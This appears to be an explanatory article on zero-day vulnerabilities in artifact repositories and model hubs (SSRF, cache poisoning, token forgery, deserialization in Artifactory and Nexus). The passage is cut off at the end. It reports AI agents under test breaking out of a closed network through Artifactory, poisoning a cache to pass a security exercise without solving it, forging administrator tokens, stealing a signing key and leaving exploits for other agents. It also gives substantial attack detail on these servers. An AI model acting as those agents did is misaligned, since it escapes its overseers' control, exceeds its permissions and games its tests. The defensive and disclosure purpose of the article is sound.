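# Zero-day vulnerabilities in artifact repositories and model hubs, and AI agents that find and exploit them

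## What artifact repositories, model hubs and zero-days are

An artifact is a built file that other people download and use. It may be a software package, a container image (a program bundled with everything it needs to run) or a set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). An artifact repository is a server that stores and distributes artifacts. The two main products for running one are JFrog Artifactory and Sonatype Nexus. A model hub is a public site where people publish and download models and datasets. The best known is Hugging Face.

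A zero-day is a software flaw that has no fix yet, because the software's maker does not know of it or has not patched it. A zero-day in a repository or hub endangers the people who download from the server as well as those who run it. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, AI models it was testing had exploited a zero-day in Artifactory to get from a closed test environment onto the internet.

### One download from start to finish

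Maven is a common tool for building Java programs. A developer who uses it lists the libraries the program needs, each with its publisher, name and version. When the build starts, Maven turns each entry into a path and requests the file at that path. It also requests the library's description file, which lists the other libraries that this one needs, and does the same for each of those. One entry in the developer's list can therefore bring in many files that nobody on the team chose.

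By default, Maven sends these requests to Maven Central, the public registry that holds most Java libraries. Anyone can publish there, but only under a publisher name they own. Many companies configure Maven to use their own server instead. According to GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories*, a company that does this can keep its private code on the same server, control which libraries its teams use and save bandwidth.

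The company's server first looks for its own copy of the file. If it has none, it requests the file from the public registry, stores it and passes it to the developer. The next developer who requests the same file gets the stored copy, as JFrog's *How Remote Repositories Work* explains, so the request doesn't leave the company.

A repository that works this way is a proxy repository, and its store of copies is a cache. Artifactory's menus use the term "remote repository" for the same thing. A local repository holds what the company's own people upload. JFrog's *Repository Management* describes virtual repositories, which put several local and remote ones behind a single address. This is convenient because administrators can swap the underlying repositories without touching any developer's machine, which is the advantage JFrog's *Virtual Repositories* emphasizes. But a developer's tool cannot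 determine from the address whether a file came from a colleague or from the internet.

Permissions on these servers usually follow three roles. An anonymous user can download, a developer can also publish, and an administrator manages repositories, users and policies. JFrog's *Remote Repositories* states that nobody can deploy a new artifact into a remote (proxy) repository, but that the server fetches a requested file if it is not yet in the cache. Anyone who can download from a proxy repository can therefore also choose what the server stores, provided that the file exists in the upstream registry. As GitHub points out, an attacker can publish an artifact on a public registry and then pull it into a company's server without having an account on that server.

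Where a company requires a login, its build machines need a credential, and some organisations give many machines the same one. OpenAI did this by design for many of its research workloads. Sharing a credential saves work, but the server then treats all the machines as one user, and each machine can read whatever the others write under that account. The server also holds its own credentials, such as the tokens and certificates Artifactory can use to log in to outside registries, so an intruder who takes over the server may gain access to those credentials as well.

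### What a model hub holds and what it does with an upload

According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site hosts over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million Spaces, which are small web applications that run on the hub. In 2024, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, by the security company HiddenLayer, put the number of models at just over 500,000.

Each model has its own repository, which here means a folder with a version history, not a server. According to Hugging Face's *Uploading models*, the folder contains at least two files, the weights and a configuration file that records details such as the number of layers. Most publishers are advised to add a model card, a page that describes the model and its limits. Some repositories also contain program code.

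A user typically loads a model with one line of code using Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library then reads the configuration, picks the matching model design from its own code, builds a model with random weights, and replaces those with the downloaded weights.

Code from a stranger can enter this process at two points. If the model's design is not in the library, the code for it comes from the publisher's repository, and the user has to switch on an option to allow this. Hugging Face advises such users to name one exact revision, so that later changes to the code do not affect them. The second, less obvious point is the weights file. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building such models, traditionally saved weights with pickle, a Python format that stores program objects. Reading a pickle file rebuilds those objects,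 which is called deserialization, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this can run arbitrary code. A newer format, Safetensors, stores only the numbers, and Transformers uses it whenever the publisher provides it.

The hub opens these files too. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that a scanner runs on every file each time someone commits a change. The hub also processes datasets in advance so that it can quickly show previews of them in the browser. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes a queue of jobs and a set of worker machines that carry them out. One job lists the parts of the dataset, another reads the first 100 rows, and a third downloads the whole dataset, converts it to Parquet (a compact format for tables) and publishes the result. The workers save their output in a cache, which the site uses to respond to visitors.

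Models have also had a conversion service, which HiddenLayer studied in 2024. To convert a model, the service had to load its weights from the old, unsafe PyTorch format. It then wrote a Safetensors version and proposed it to the model's owner as a change. Anyone could request a conversion for any public model, and the service's account had made 42,657 contributions across the site by the time of the study.

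### Three places where a hostile file can take effect

| Place | What happens to a file there | What an attacker can reach | Who has to act on a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repository server | The server fetches, stores and serves it, and often unpacks and reads it | Stored artifacts and the server's credentials | The customer, if the server is self-hosted; otherwise the maker |
| The hub's processing workers | Workers scan, preview or convert it | The worker, its credentials and perhaps the hub's internal systems | The hub |
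| The user's machine | A tool installs the package or loads the model | The user's files, credentials and network | The user, who must update the software or stop using the file |

The repository servers that GitHub examined open the artifacts they store, although in principle a server need not. They expand archives, analyse description files, work out dependencies between packages, check for malware and display the contents to administrators. These features are useful, but each one passes a stranger's file to a program that may mishandle it. GitHub's researcher, who had built automated security scanners, considered flaws of this type very hard for such tools to detect, and looked for them by reading source code.

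A hub's worker processes have the same problem on a larger scale, since all they do is process files from strangers. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI platforms are "uniquely exposed" in the data-processing pipeline.

### A flawed distributor and a malicious artifact

News reports about "malware on Hugging Face" mostly concern malicious uploads rather than a flaw in Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes a typical case, in which the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had got past the hub's scanning tool. The hub quickly removed them after the report. HiddenLayer has since found malicious code in a trending repository with over 200,000 downloads in a single day. In both cases, the publishers could upload their files as any user can, without breaking into the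 hub.

Users can partly protect themselves against malicious artifacts by choosing publishers carefully. This helps much less when the flaw is in the distributor, because an attacker who controls the server can put a malicious file under a name that people already trust. Deleting the file does not help for long if the vulnerability is not fixed. An attacker can also use a malicious artifact to attack the distributor, if the server or one of its workers opens the file.

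### How flaws get numbers, scores and deadlines

A reported flaw normally receives a CVE, a public identifier for that one vulnerability. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors the CVE system and describes it in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. Authorised organisations, which can include software makers, assign CVE numbers within an agreed scope. A published record needs at least the number, a description and one public reference. An organisation can reserve a number before it publishes anything, so a zero-day may already have a CVE with no public details.

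JFrog assigns the CVE numbers for its own products. Its advisory for CVE-2026-82329, dated 28 August 2026, is a fair example of what JFrog tells customers. JFrog rated the flaw critical because, under the default configuration, someone with network access and no login might gain administrator rights. The company had already protected its cloud service, but customers with self-hosted servers had to upgrade, or apply a workaround until they could. By the definition above, the flaw stopped being a zero-day once the fix existed. Servers without the fix were still as vulnerable as before, and attackers could now learn from the advisory that the flaw existed.

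The rating in such an advisory reflects severity, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and treats 9 and above as critical. Until recently a customer could often compare two scores for the same flaw, because NIST, the US standards institute, added its own score to entries in its National Vulnerability Database even when the assigning organisation had supplied one. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would no longer do so routinely. CVE submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the institute could not clear its backlog even after processing a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025. For a flaw in a commercial repository, the only score on file may now be the one from the repository's maker.

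Unlike severity ratings, which judge what could happen, CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is based on evidence of actual attacks. CISA adds a flaw when it has a CVE, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it or tried to, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. Attacks on a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract intruders, count as evidence, but scanning, security research and published demonstration code do not. CISA set up the catalog alongside a directive, BOD 22-01, that required US federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines.

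CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* held 1,371 entries in 2025, while NIST processed 42,000 vulnerabilities in that year alone. Because CISA lists so few flaws, a listing is a strong reason to patch at once. Absence from the catalog is poor evidence of safety, especially for zero-days, because CISA lists a flaw only after an attack has come to light and the flaw has a CVE number and a remedy.

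### Why a flaw here reaches further

A serious flaw in an ordinary web server can expose the server's data and let an attacker alter its pages, but browsers limit what those pages can do to visitors' computers. Build tools give their users much less protection. Maven's security model, which GitHub quotes, assumes that users trust the code, dependencies and repositories in their builds, and makes them responsible for isolating anything they do not trust. If an attacker replaces a popular artifact, the clients that download it will run the attacker's code.

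Download tools compare a file with its digest, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. This protects against a replaced file only if the client recorded the digest before the attack or got it from somewhere else. If the digest comes from the same server as the file, an intruder can change both, as GitHub also notes.

Caching then spreads the damage, since one false copy can go to everyone who requests that name. The small number of repository products also spreads it. At the time of GitHub's survey, Spring and Atlassian ran their public Maven repositories on Artifactory, while Apache and JBoss ran theirs on Nexus 2. Companies use the same two product families internally, so a single flaw can be present at both ends of the download path. On a model hub, one file can spread widely without a cache. HiddenLayer found a Google image model on Hugging Face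 with more than 3.8 million downloads in a month.

A repository also tends to sit at a sensitive point in the network. OpenAI placed Artifactory between its research containers and the public registries so that the containers would not contact the registries directly. This design is sensible, but it gives the server a connection that the machines behind it lack, and anyone who can misuse the server's requests can use that connection.

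Most flaws in a repository do not have all of these consequences. On 12 August 2026 JFrog published 25 advisories for Artifactory, and many of them concerned users who could read package information they had no right to see, a leak that may stay within the company. Two others, both rated high, concerned untrusted content or altered metadata in the cache, and one of them required no login. Flaws like these two, and any that give an attacker control of the server, are the main worry for anyone downstream.

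## How a repository can be made to fetch or store the wrong thing

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker changes where a proxy repository sends a request, so the server may contact a machine that the attacker could not reach directly. Cache poisoning changes the name under which the server stores a response, and other clients may then receive the attacker's file when they request one they trust. Artifactory had flaws of both types in 2026, and AI agents at OpenAI exploited both.

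### How a request goes to the wrong address

An administrator who sets up a proxy repository gives it the address of an upstream registry, such as Maven Central. The client supplies only a path, which the server joins to that address to make the request, so the client can request files only from that registry.

This division works well for Maven, where the path follows from a library's publisher, name and version. In some other formats, the registry first returns a description of the package that includes the file's full web address, which may be on another host. Cargo, the package tool for the Rust programming language, and Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, can both work this way. The proxy has to fetch the file from that address for the client. If the proxy passes the address to the client and later accepts it back in a request, the client can substitute a different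 address.

The server therefore needs to check the destination just before it connects. It should accept only the upstream host and any download hosts the administrator has approved, and refuse addresses on the internal network or the server itself. If the upstream replies with a redirect, the new address needs the same check. The check can still fail if the code that inspects an address and the code that opens the connection identify different parts of it as the host.

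An attacker who gets past the check can use the server's internet connection. The server can often reach internal services that refuse connections from a build machine. It can also connect to itself through the loopback address, which works only from inside the machine, and some software has weaker identity checks for requests that arrive that way.

OpenAI's timeline includes several examples of SSRF through Artifactory. On 8 May 2026, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open Google Drive links because its container had no internet access. It tried SSRF through Artifactory and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly by using information that agents had left for one another on the same server. On 4 June an agent directed a request to a public web relay service, and on 12 June one reached Artifactory's loopback interface, which returned the system version. The version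 is not very sensitive information, but the reply confirmed that a client could query the server from the inside.

### Six advisories for seven package formats

JFrog published four advisories for SSRF in Artifactory on 27 July 2026 and two more on 25 August. The last column of the table gives the fix for the newest release line that JFrog listed as affected.

| Package format | CVE | Who could misuse it | JFrog's rating | Fixed in |
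|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform | CVE-2026-65924 | Any logged-in user, or anyone if anonymous access was on | Medium | 7.161.15 |
| Ansible (server configuration) | CVE-2026-65923 | A user with certain repository access | Medium | 7.161.15 |
| Cargo | CVE-2026-65925 | A user who could read the Cargo repository | Medium | 7.161.15 |
| Pub (the Dart language), Terraform and Docker | CVE-2026-65618 | A user with few privileges | Medium | 7.133.6 |
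| VCS (source code from version control) | CVE-2026-70551 | A user who could read the VCS repository | High | 7.161.19 |
| CocoaPods (libraries for Apple devices) | CVE-2026-70548 | A user with few privileges | Low | 7.161.19 |

Through the Terraform flaw CVE-2026-65924, a user could make Artifactory send web requests to arbitrary destinations and could read the responses, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-65924 Detail* (2026). If a company allowed anonymous downloads from an affected repository, any machine that could reach the server could in effect use its internet connection.

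The Cargo flaw also returned the response, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026) gives it a score of 6.5. An attacker needed only read access to the Cargo repository, which any machine that builds Rust programs through Artifactory also needs. Less is public about the Ansible flaw. MITRE's *Potential server-side request forgery in Artifactory Ansible repository handling* (2026) attributes it to weak URL validation, rates it 6.8 and credits Khai Tran of OpenAI with finding it. It also rates the attack as complex because the attack depended on particular access conditions.

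JFrog's advisories seldom describe the faulty code, but the VCS entry does. A user with read access could replace the repository's configured origin or supply a complete URL. Either method let the user choose the host, which only the administrator should be able to do.

Each package format has its own rules for where an address may appear and how to write it, so each handler in Artifactory needs its own code to read addresses. A fix in one handler may not protect another, or even protect the same handler from a second flaw. stack.watch's *CVE-2026-65618 Artifactory URL Validation Exposes Internal Services* (2026) describes a single weakness across the Pub, Terraform and Docker handlers, which JFrog fixed in version 7.133.6. But according to JFrog's version lists, the releases from 7.133.6 up to 7.133.27 still contained the other Terraform flaw. Customers who moved to 7.161.15 in July had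 to upgrade again in August for the VCS and CocoaPods flaws.

A sounder design would send every handler's outbound requests through one piece of code that checks the final destination. This is hard to build because the code would need a list of the outside download hosts that each format legitimately uses. In the meantime, administrators can delete proxy repositories for formats their company doesn't use. The Terraform, Cargo and VCS flaws, at least, worked through a proxy repository of the matching format, so a server without one was probably not exposed to them.

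OpenAI staff rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July, blocked the vulnerable paths they knew about and restricted the types of request agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses then failed, but on 8 July agents reached a public website through Artifactory again. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's models had found zero-days in self-hosted Artifactory that could give unintended internet access. Neither JFrog's post nor OpenAI's technical report matches the individual SSRF requests to CVE numbers, so it is unclear which flaws in the table the agents used.

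The medium ratings look low for a type of flaw that let agents out of a closed environment, partly because of what the score measures. MITRE's record for the Ansible flaw lists its scope as "unchanged", so the score counts harm to Artifactory but not to other systems an attacker might reach through it. A company whose repository server is the only way out of an isolated network should treat such a flaw as more serious than its rating.

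### CVE-2026-66384 and the substituted container image

In an SSRF attack, the server sends a request to an unapproved destination. In cache poisoning, the destination may be legitimate, but the server stores the file under the wrong name. For each request, a proxy repository must determine which file to request from the upstream registry and which name to store it under. The two match if the server derives both from the same normalized path, but if separate pieces of code interpret the original request, an attacker can look for a request that they interpret differently.

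CVE-2026-66384 was a disagreement of this type in how Artifactory handled container images. A container image consists of layers, which hold the files, and a manifest, which lists the layers. People usually refer to an image by a readable name, and the server looks up the manifest for that name.

From 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI, an agent taking a cybersecurity test used the flaw to replace an image belonging to CyberGym, a set of security exercises. Related agents first published their own image on an outside artifact-storage platform, using a customer's account whose credentials had already leaked onto the internet. The agent then sent Artifactory a specially constructed request. Artifactory interpreted the request as pointing to the agents' image when fetching from the external registry, but to the trusted CyberGym image when choosing where to cache the result, so it stored the agents'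 image under CyberGym's name.

The agent was trying to pass a test that required it to break into a target container by developing an exploit. If the test system had created or restarted the target after the substitution, the system could have pulled the false image and run it automatically. The agent could then have run any command on the target without solving the exercise.

OpenAI confirmed that the agents had published the image and substituted it in the cache. It found no evidence that any other workload had pulled or run the false image, and the substitution played no part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. The case is good evidence that an AI agent can poison a real cache with a zero-day, but it caused no known harm downstream. A target that identified its image by a previously recorded digest rather than by name would have rejected the replacement.

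JFrog's advisory of 12 August says the flaw let a logged-in user write data outside the intended Docker cache path under specific conditions. JFrog classified it as a failure to keep a path within a restricted directory, and fixed it in versions 7.146.35 and 7.161.16. The copy of the CVE record in Lutra Security's *Authenticated users may write data outside the intended Docker cache path* (2026) gives the flaw a score of only 5.3 because the attack is complex and requires a login, although it rates the effect on integrity as high. The record credits Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI with finding the flaw and does not mention the agent.

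Two weeks later, the flaw was in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Paganini (2026) in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*. Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) gives the listing date as 27 August and the deadline for action as 10 September. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, identifies it as a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Security research does not qualify a flaw for the catalog, so if the agents' exploit was CISA's only evidence, CISA must have treated an AI model's unplanned behaviour during a test as a real attack. Sorting flaws by score alone would have put this one far down the list.

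### CVE-2024-6915, an older flaw of the same type

Two years earlier, Michael Stepankin of GitHub Security Lab had found a similar disagreement, CVE-2024-6915, while studying Maven proxies. GitHub published much more about how that flaw works than JFrog has about the 2026 one.

Artifactory treated one punctuation mark in a path as the end of the artifact's name and the start of optional parameters. It used only the part before the mark to choose where to cache the file, but it sent the whole path to the upstream registry. Many web servers normalise a path before using it, resolving any instruction to go up a folder. An upstream registry that did this could return a different file, which Artifactory then stored under the name before the mark.

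The attack had three requirements. First, the attacker needed permission to make the proxy cache something, which anonymous users had on some servers. Second, the upstream registry had to normalise paths. In GitHub's tests, Apache, JitPack, npm, the Docker registry and a Go registry did this in a way that helped an attacker, but Maven Central, RubyGems and the Python Package Index did not. Third, the attacker needed hostile content on the upstream server. The simple way to put it there was to publish a package. Where that was impossible, a weakness in the upstream website, such as a page that redirected visitors to any address, might have been enough.

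Stepankin demonstrated the flaw on an Artifactory server that proxied npm, the main registry for JavaScript. He replaced the description file of a small package, is-even, with that of another, is-odd. The npm client warned that the names did not match, but it still downloaded and ran the wrong package. Like Maven, the client trusts the registry it downloads from.

JFrog rated the flaw critical and paid a $5,000 bounty, which GitHub gave to charity. On 5 August 2024, JFrog listed patched versions for eight release lines and said it had already updated its cloud service. For customers who could not upgrade, it suggested disabling anonymous access or removing the anonymous account's permission to add files to the cache of a remote repository. Either change would stop anonymous users from planting files there, but a logged-in user could presumably still do so. Fixing the flaw required changing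 how Artifactory validated its input.

Anonymous users could exploit the 2024 flaw on some servers, while the 2026 flaw required a login, which helps explain the large gap between their ratings. In both cases, a client requested one thing by name and received another. AVID's *JFrog Artifactory Cache Poisoning (CVE-2024-6915)* (2026), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, covers the older flaw because companies also use Artifactory to distribute models, dependencies and containers to AI systems.

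After fixing CVE-2024-6915, JFrog disclosed another path-handling flaw in August 2026. CVE-2026-66381 let a user with read access and the cache permission reach content outside the part of an upstream server that the administrator had configured. Unlike that flaw, CVE-2026-69105 required no login, and it let an attacker get untrusted package content into the cache. Lutra Security's *Potential package cache integrity issue in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) lists the second flaw's severity score as 8.1 and shows that it affected only the 7.161 line and required some action by a user.

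### A poisoned index

Many package tools first read an index, a list of available packages and where to get them. An attacker who poisons the index can misdirect people who download packages. The security company Oligo found that an attacker could do this in Artifactory without changing the packages themselves. *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-69106, which has a score of 8.8.

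Large installations often put a routing server in front of Artifactory. The router adds a header, a line of extra information containing the address the client originally used. Artifactory didn't check that the router had written this header, so outside clients could supply their own. Artifactory wrote the supplied address into the indexes it generated for Helm, a package format for applications that run on container clusters.

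On its own, the false header might have harmed only the person who sent it. But Artifactory stored the generated index in a shared cache, under a 32-bit hash of the address. Such a hash has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and the Java function that produced it was not designed to resist deliberate collisions. An attacker could construct a different address with the same hash as the genuine one, and later users would receive the poisoned index.

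The npm handler's guard against this kind of caching problem checked two other headers but missed this one. As with SSRF, the existing protection was incomplete. JFrog fixed the flaw in version 7.146.28. Oligo also advised administrators to have the router delete or overwrite any such header from a client, and to disable anonymous access where nobody needs it.

### What GitHub found in Nexus and Reposilite

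GitHub's study covered Artifactory, Sonatype Nexus and Reposilite, an open-source repository manager. An attacker could make almost every product it tested store a file under a strange name, because the proxy and the upstream server decoded special characters differently. This was mostly harmless, since ordinary clients wouldn't request such a name, but it became dangerous when the attacker could choose a name that the server treated specially.

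Nexus 2 kept a small file of attributes for each artifact in a special folder next to the artifacts, and it blocked outside requests for that folder. The block depended on how the folder's address was written, and Stepankin found another way to write it that got through (CVE-2024-5082). One attribute made Nexus treat an artifact's content as a template and carry out the instructions in it. An attacker who could upload a file and then edit its attributes could therefore use template injection to run commands on the server.

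An anonymous user could have exploited the proxy function through the same kind of path confusion as in Artifactory, making Nexus fetch a file from an upstream registry and store it in the protected folder. Apache's snapshot repository normalised paths in the way the attack required, and Nexus had that repository switched on by default. The attacker would still have needed to publish a suitable file there. Stepankin considered an attack on Nexus servers worldwide plausible, but the publishing step remains unproven because he did not test it on Apache's live systems.

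Attackers could exploit a second Nexus 2 flaw, CVE-2024-5083, if a logged-in administrator opened a hostile artifact. A script inside the artifact could then act with the administrator's rights and modify other artifacts. This was possible because Nexus displayed artifacts from the same web address as its administration pages, so a browser gave both the same privileges. Reposilite had the same weakness. GitHub recommended that servers make the browser either isolate the content or download it without displaying it. Isolated content can still include a fake login page, while forced downloads are less convenient for people who want to inspect a file. Sonatype fixed both Nexus flaws in version 2.15.2.

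## Flaws in logins, permissions and package parsing

Companies usually give their build machines accounts that can do little more than download packages. In 2026, researchers and AI agents found several flaws in Artifactory that let someone with such an account become an administrator. Some made the server issue an administrator's credentials to the wrong person. Others let an attacker run code on the server while it opened a package, and that code could then steal the key the server uses to make credentials.

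### What a server must check in an access token

After a login, a server usually issues an access token, a short piece of text that the client sends with later requests instead of a password. The token contains a username, the issuer (the service that created the token), the scope (what the holder may do) and an expiry time. Anyone can write text like this, so the server adds a signature, a value it computes from the text with a private key. Other parts of the system can verify the signature with the matching public key but cannot use that key to create signatures.

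When a client presents a token, the server must verify the signature, because otherwise the client could have forged it. The server must also check that it accepts the issuer, that the scope covers the requested action and that the token has not expired. Deleting a user does not change the tokens that user already holds, so the server also needs a way to revoke them. Artifactory had a medium-rated flaw, CVE-2026-66376, that could leave a deleted user's credentials valid for a short period.

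Many access tokens expire quickly, so a server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for a new access token. The server must then decide what rights to give the new token. It can safely copy them from the old access token only if it has verified that token's signature. The ordinary check would reject an old token that has expired, so a programmer can't reuse it unchanged. Any separate code for this case has to repeat every check except the one for expiry.

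### The refresh-token flaw

OpenAI reported that on 26 June 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test exploited an old token-refresh function in the company's own Artifactory server. The agents had a login shared by many research workloads. One agent used it to get a genuine refresh token, then submitted that token with a forged access token that had administrator scope and an invalid signature. Artifactory should have refused the request, but it returned a new token with administrator rights and a valid signature, which the rest of the server would accept. Within 22 minutes, agents had used these rights to create two local administrator accounts.

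The flaw is almost certainly CVE-2026-65616, although OpenAI's report gives no CVE number. JFrog describes that CVE as incorrect validation of a refresh token's signature, which lets an ordinary user obtain a signed administrator token. OpenAI's account differs slightly in that it places the invalid signature on the access token that accompanied the refresh token. OpenCVE's *Potential privilege escalation to JFrog administrator privileges* (2026) gives a score of 8.8 and shows that JFrog reserved the number on 22 July, 16 days after OpenAI reported a vulnerability to the company.

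The server can avoid this mistake by verifying the old token before it copies anything, or by taking the user's rights from its own records. JFrog fixed the flaw in version 7.146.27 and listed every earlier version as affected, without naming a fix for the older release lines. A customer who installed 7.133.27, which fixed several other flaws JFrog announced the same day, would still have been vulnerable according to JFrog's list. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable token functions when it rebuilt its server and stopped giving new workloads the shared login.

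### Genuine tokens with the wrong rights

In CVE-2026-42016, Artifactory verified the token's signature and issuer but not its scope, so a user could present a genuine token for an action it did not permit. The server had to compare the token's scope with the requested action. Stricter signature checks would not have helped, because the signature was valid.

MITRE's *Incorrect authorization validation of user token in JFrog Artifactory allows Privilege Escalation* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 8.1 and credits Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI with finding it. JFrog had reserved the CVE number on 23 April, two months before the agents exploited the refresh function. OpenAI staff had therefore probably found one serious error in how Artifactory handled tokens by then, but this did not lead anyone to find the error in the refresh function before the agents did.

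JFrog disclosed several more flaws of this general type in July and August, and rated all the ones in the table high severity. The last column gives the fix for the newest release line that JFrog listed as affected.

| CVE | What the attacker needed | What Artifactory did wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65616 | An ordinary login | Issued a new token without properly verifying a signature | 7.146.27 |
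| CVE-2026-42016 | An ordinary login | Verified signature and issuer, but not scope | 7.133.11 |
| CVE-2026-66015 | An ordinary login | Let a username alter the scope | 7.161.15 |
| CVE-2026-66014 | Specific conditions, not public | Let internal requests through when authentication failed | 7.161.15 |
| CVE-2026-42017 | An ordinary login | Exposed privileged credentials while handling events | 7.146.8 |
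| CVE-2026-68757 | A valid single sign-on response | Did not properly verify the response's signature | 7.161.16 |
| CVE-2026-68759 | An integration credential | Did not properly verify a signature | 7.161.16 |

JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* describes CVE-2026-66015 as "username-based scope injection". This suggests that Artifactory used the username to build part of an access token's scope, which lists the rights the token grants, so a specially chosen username could add rights. The token could then pass every later check because Artifactory signed it with the extra rights already included.

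The same release notes attribute CVE-2026-66014 to "fail-open behavior" in high-availability installations, where several servers work as one. A check fails open if the server allows a request it cannot finish checking. This keeps the installation running when one part has a fault, but an attacker who can cause the fault may get in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.8. The integration-credential flaw has a lower score, 7.2 in Lutra Security's *Integration credential holders may impersonate users in JFrog Access* (2026), because the attacker must already have high privileges.

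### When two components read a path differently

Artifactory's cache poisoning flaws arose when two pieces of code interpreted the same path differently. The security company NetSPI found that the same kind of mismatch could also let an attacker bypass the login. Its researchers used Anthropic's Claude to help trace Artifactory's decompiled code and reported their findings to JFrog in April 2026.

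Artifactory lets programs in Amazon's cloud exchange their Amazon identity for an Artifactory token. A filter verifies the identity first, but it runs only if the request's path matches a stored pattern. The code that directs requests to the token function also accepted forms of the path that the pattern didn't match, so a request with a slightly different path bypassed the filter and still reached the function. The function did not check that the filter had identified the caller. Because there was no identity, the web framework had filled in a default user called "anonymous", and Artifactory issued a one-hour token in that name.

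Switching off anonymous access did not prevent this, because Artifactory enforced the setting only on two other login paths. The token also gave access to many functions intended for logged-in users, because "anonymous" is a real account in Artifactory's database with the ordinary user role. JFrog assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42018, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42018* (2026) gives it a score of 7.5. A token function can guard against such a bypass by checking for a verified Amazon identity itself and refusing the request if there is none.

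NetSPI combined this flaw with three others, which JFrog grouped under CVE-2026-69107:

- A deprecated feature for saving search results did not check whether the user had permission to read the saved item.
- The export function for those results copied the file without checking permissions either, and a user could make it write outside the intended folder. NetSPI used this to copy a private artifact into a folder that the web server made public.
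- The router at the front of Artifactory and the web server behind it interpreted paths differently, so an outsider could reach that folder.

Together the flaws let someone with no account download any artifact whose repository and path they knew. An attacker could also guess these, because the search feature responded differently if the artifact did not exist. In a simple test installation, where an attacker can contact the inner web server directly, the attack did not need the router flaw.

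The chain let an attacker steal files but not take control of the server. A user who could already upload files might have used the export flaw to write their own file to some parts of the disk. However, Artifactory added a timestamp to the folder name, which blocked some common ways of turning that file write into code execution.

On 9 July, OpenAI's agents also obtained anonymous tokens, which were valid for a year. They used a token function that Artifactory exposed through its web interface. OpenAI does not identify the flaw, so it may not be the one NetSPI found. The agents then tried and failed to obtain administrator rights. Four days later they succeeded by another method, which did not depend on a token-checking error.

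### Running code by getting the server to read a package

Artifactory used JRuby, a version of Ruby that runs inside Java programs, to process packages in RubyGems, Ruby's package format. Ruby has its own format for storing objects, and rebuilding an object from untrusted bytes can run code, as with the pickle format for model weights. The attacker chooses which objects the server creates and what they contain. Some combinations can make the program run a command, even if every class is a normal part of the software.

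On 13 July, the agents put a specially made RubyGems package on an outside platform and had Artifactory fetch and cache it. A further request made Artifactory process the package. According to OpenAI, the server deserialized the package's nested contents and dependencies, without a sandbox, before verifying that this was safe. The agents' code therefore ran before a check could reject the package. The code took the key that Artifactory used to sign tokens, and the agents used it to make themselves an administrator token.

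The agents signed this token with the real key, so even perfect token checks would have accepted it. On 19 July, agents using a different model found the signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that anyone could read. They made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it. Fixing the RubyGems flaw does not invalidate a stolen key, so an administrator has to replace the key as well as install the patch.

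The RubyGems flaw is probably CVE-2026-65617. JFrog's advisory describes a "package-handling deserialization weakness" that a low-privileged user could exploit, possibly to run code. Its release notes identify the packages as Gems. JFrog fixed the flaw in 7.161.15 and in five older release lines. The advisory's title places the code execution in a "package service container", which suggests that some of the package handling runs separately from the rest of Artifactory. If this is the flaw the agents used, that separation did not protect the signing key at OpenAI.

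Sonatype Nexus had a deserialization flaw in its handling of the licence files that customers upload. GCVE's *GHSA-MFX4-8G7Q-P97W* (2026) describes how a user with permission to install licences could upload a specially made file and run operating-system commands with the rights of the Nexus process. The flaw, CVE-2026-10748, affected every Nexus 3 version before 3.92.0. The record credits Rahul Maini "with Hacktron AI". Few users should have this permission, which makes the flaw much harder to exploit than the RubyGems one. But an intruder with a stolen administrator account could use it to get from Nexus into the machine it runs on.

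The safest fix for both types of file is to use a format that holds only data. If the server has to read an object format, it can allow a short list of classes and reject all others before it creates any object. Running the reader in a process with no keys and no network access would limit the damage if the list allows an unsafe class.

### Archives that write outside their folder

An archive contains a name for each file inside it, and the name can include folders or an instruction to go up a folder. A server that joins this name to its own destination folder without checking it may write the file somewhere else on the disk, an attack known as path traversal.

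Artifactory had such a flaw, CVE-2026-65921, in the code that unpacks archives of build results. According to JFrog, the server validated the paths in an archive but let some traversal entries through. A reliable check resolves each file's final location, including any links, and allows the write only if that location is inside the permitted folder. Searching the name for suspicious characters is less reliable, because there may be another way to write the same path.

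JFrog rated the flaw high but did not publish what an attacker could overwrite. The consequences depend on which folders the Artifactory process can write to. If the server loads programs or settings from one of them, an attacker may be able to run code by writing a file there. JFrog warned that writing arbitrary files through an older Artifactory flaw, CVE-2023-42661, could lead to remote code execution. Another path traversal flaw from August 2026, CVE-2026-66382, let a logged-in user write files outside Artifactory's work directory, and JFrog rated it only medium.

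### Why an administrator can often run code

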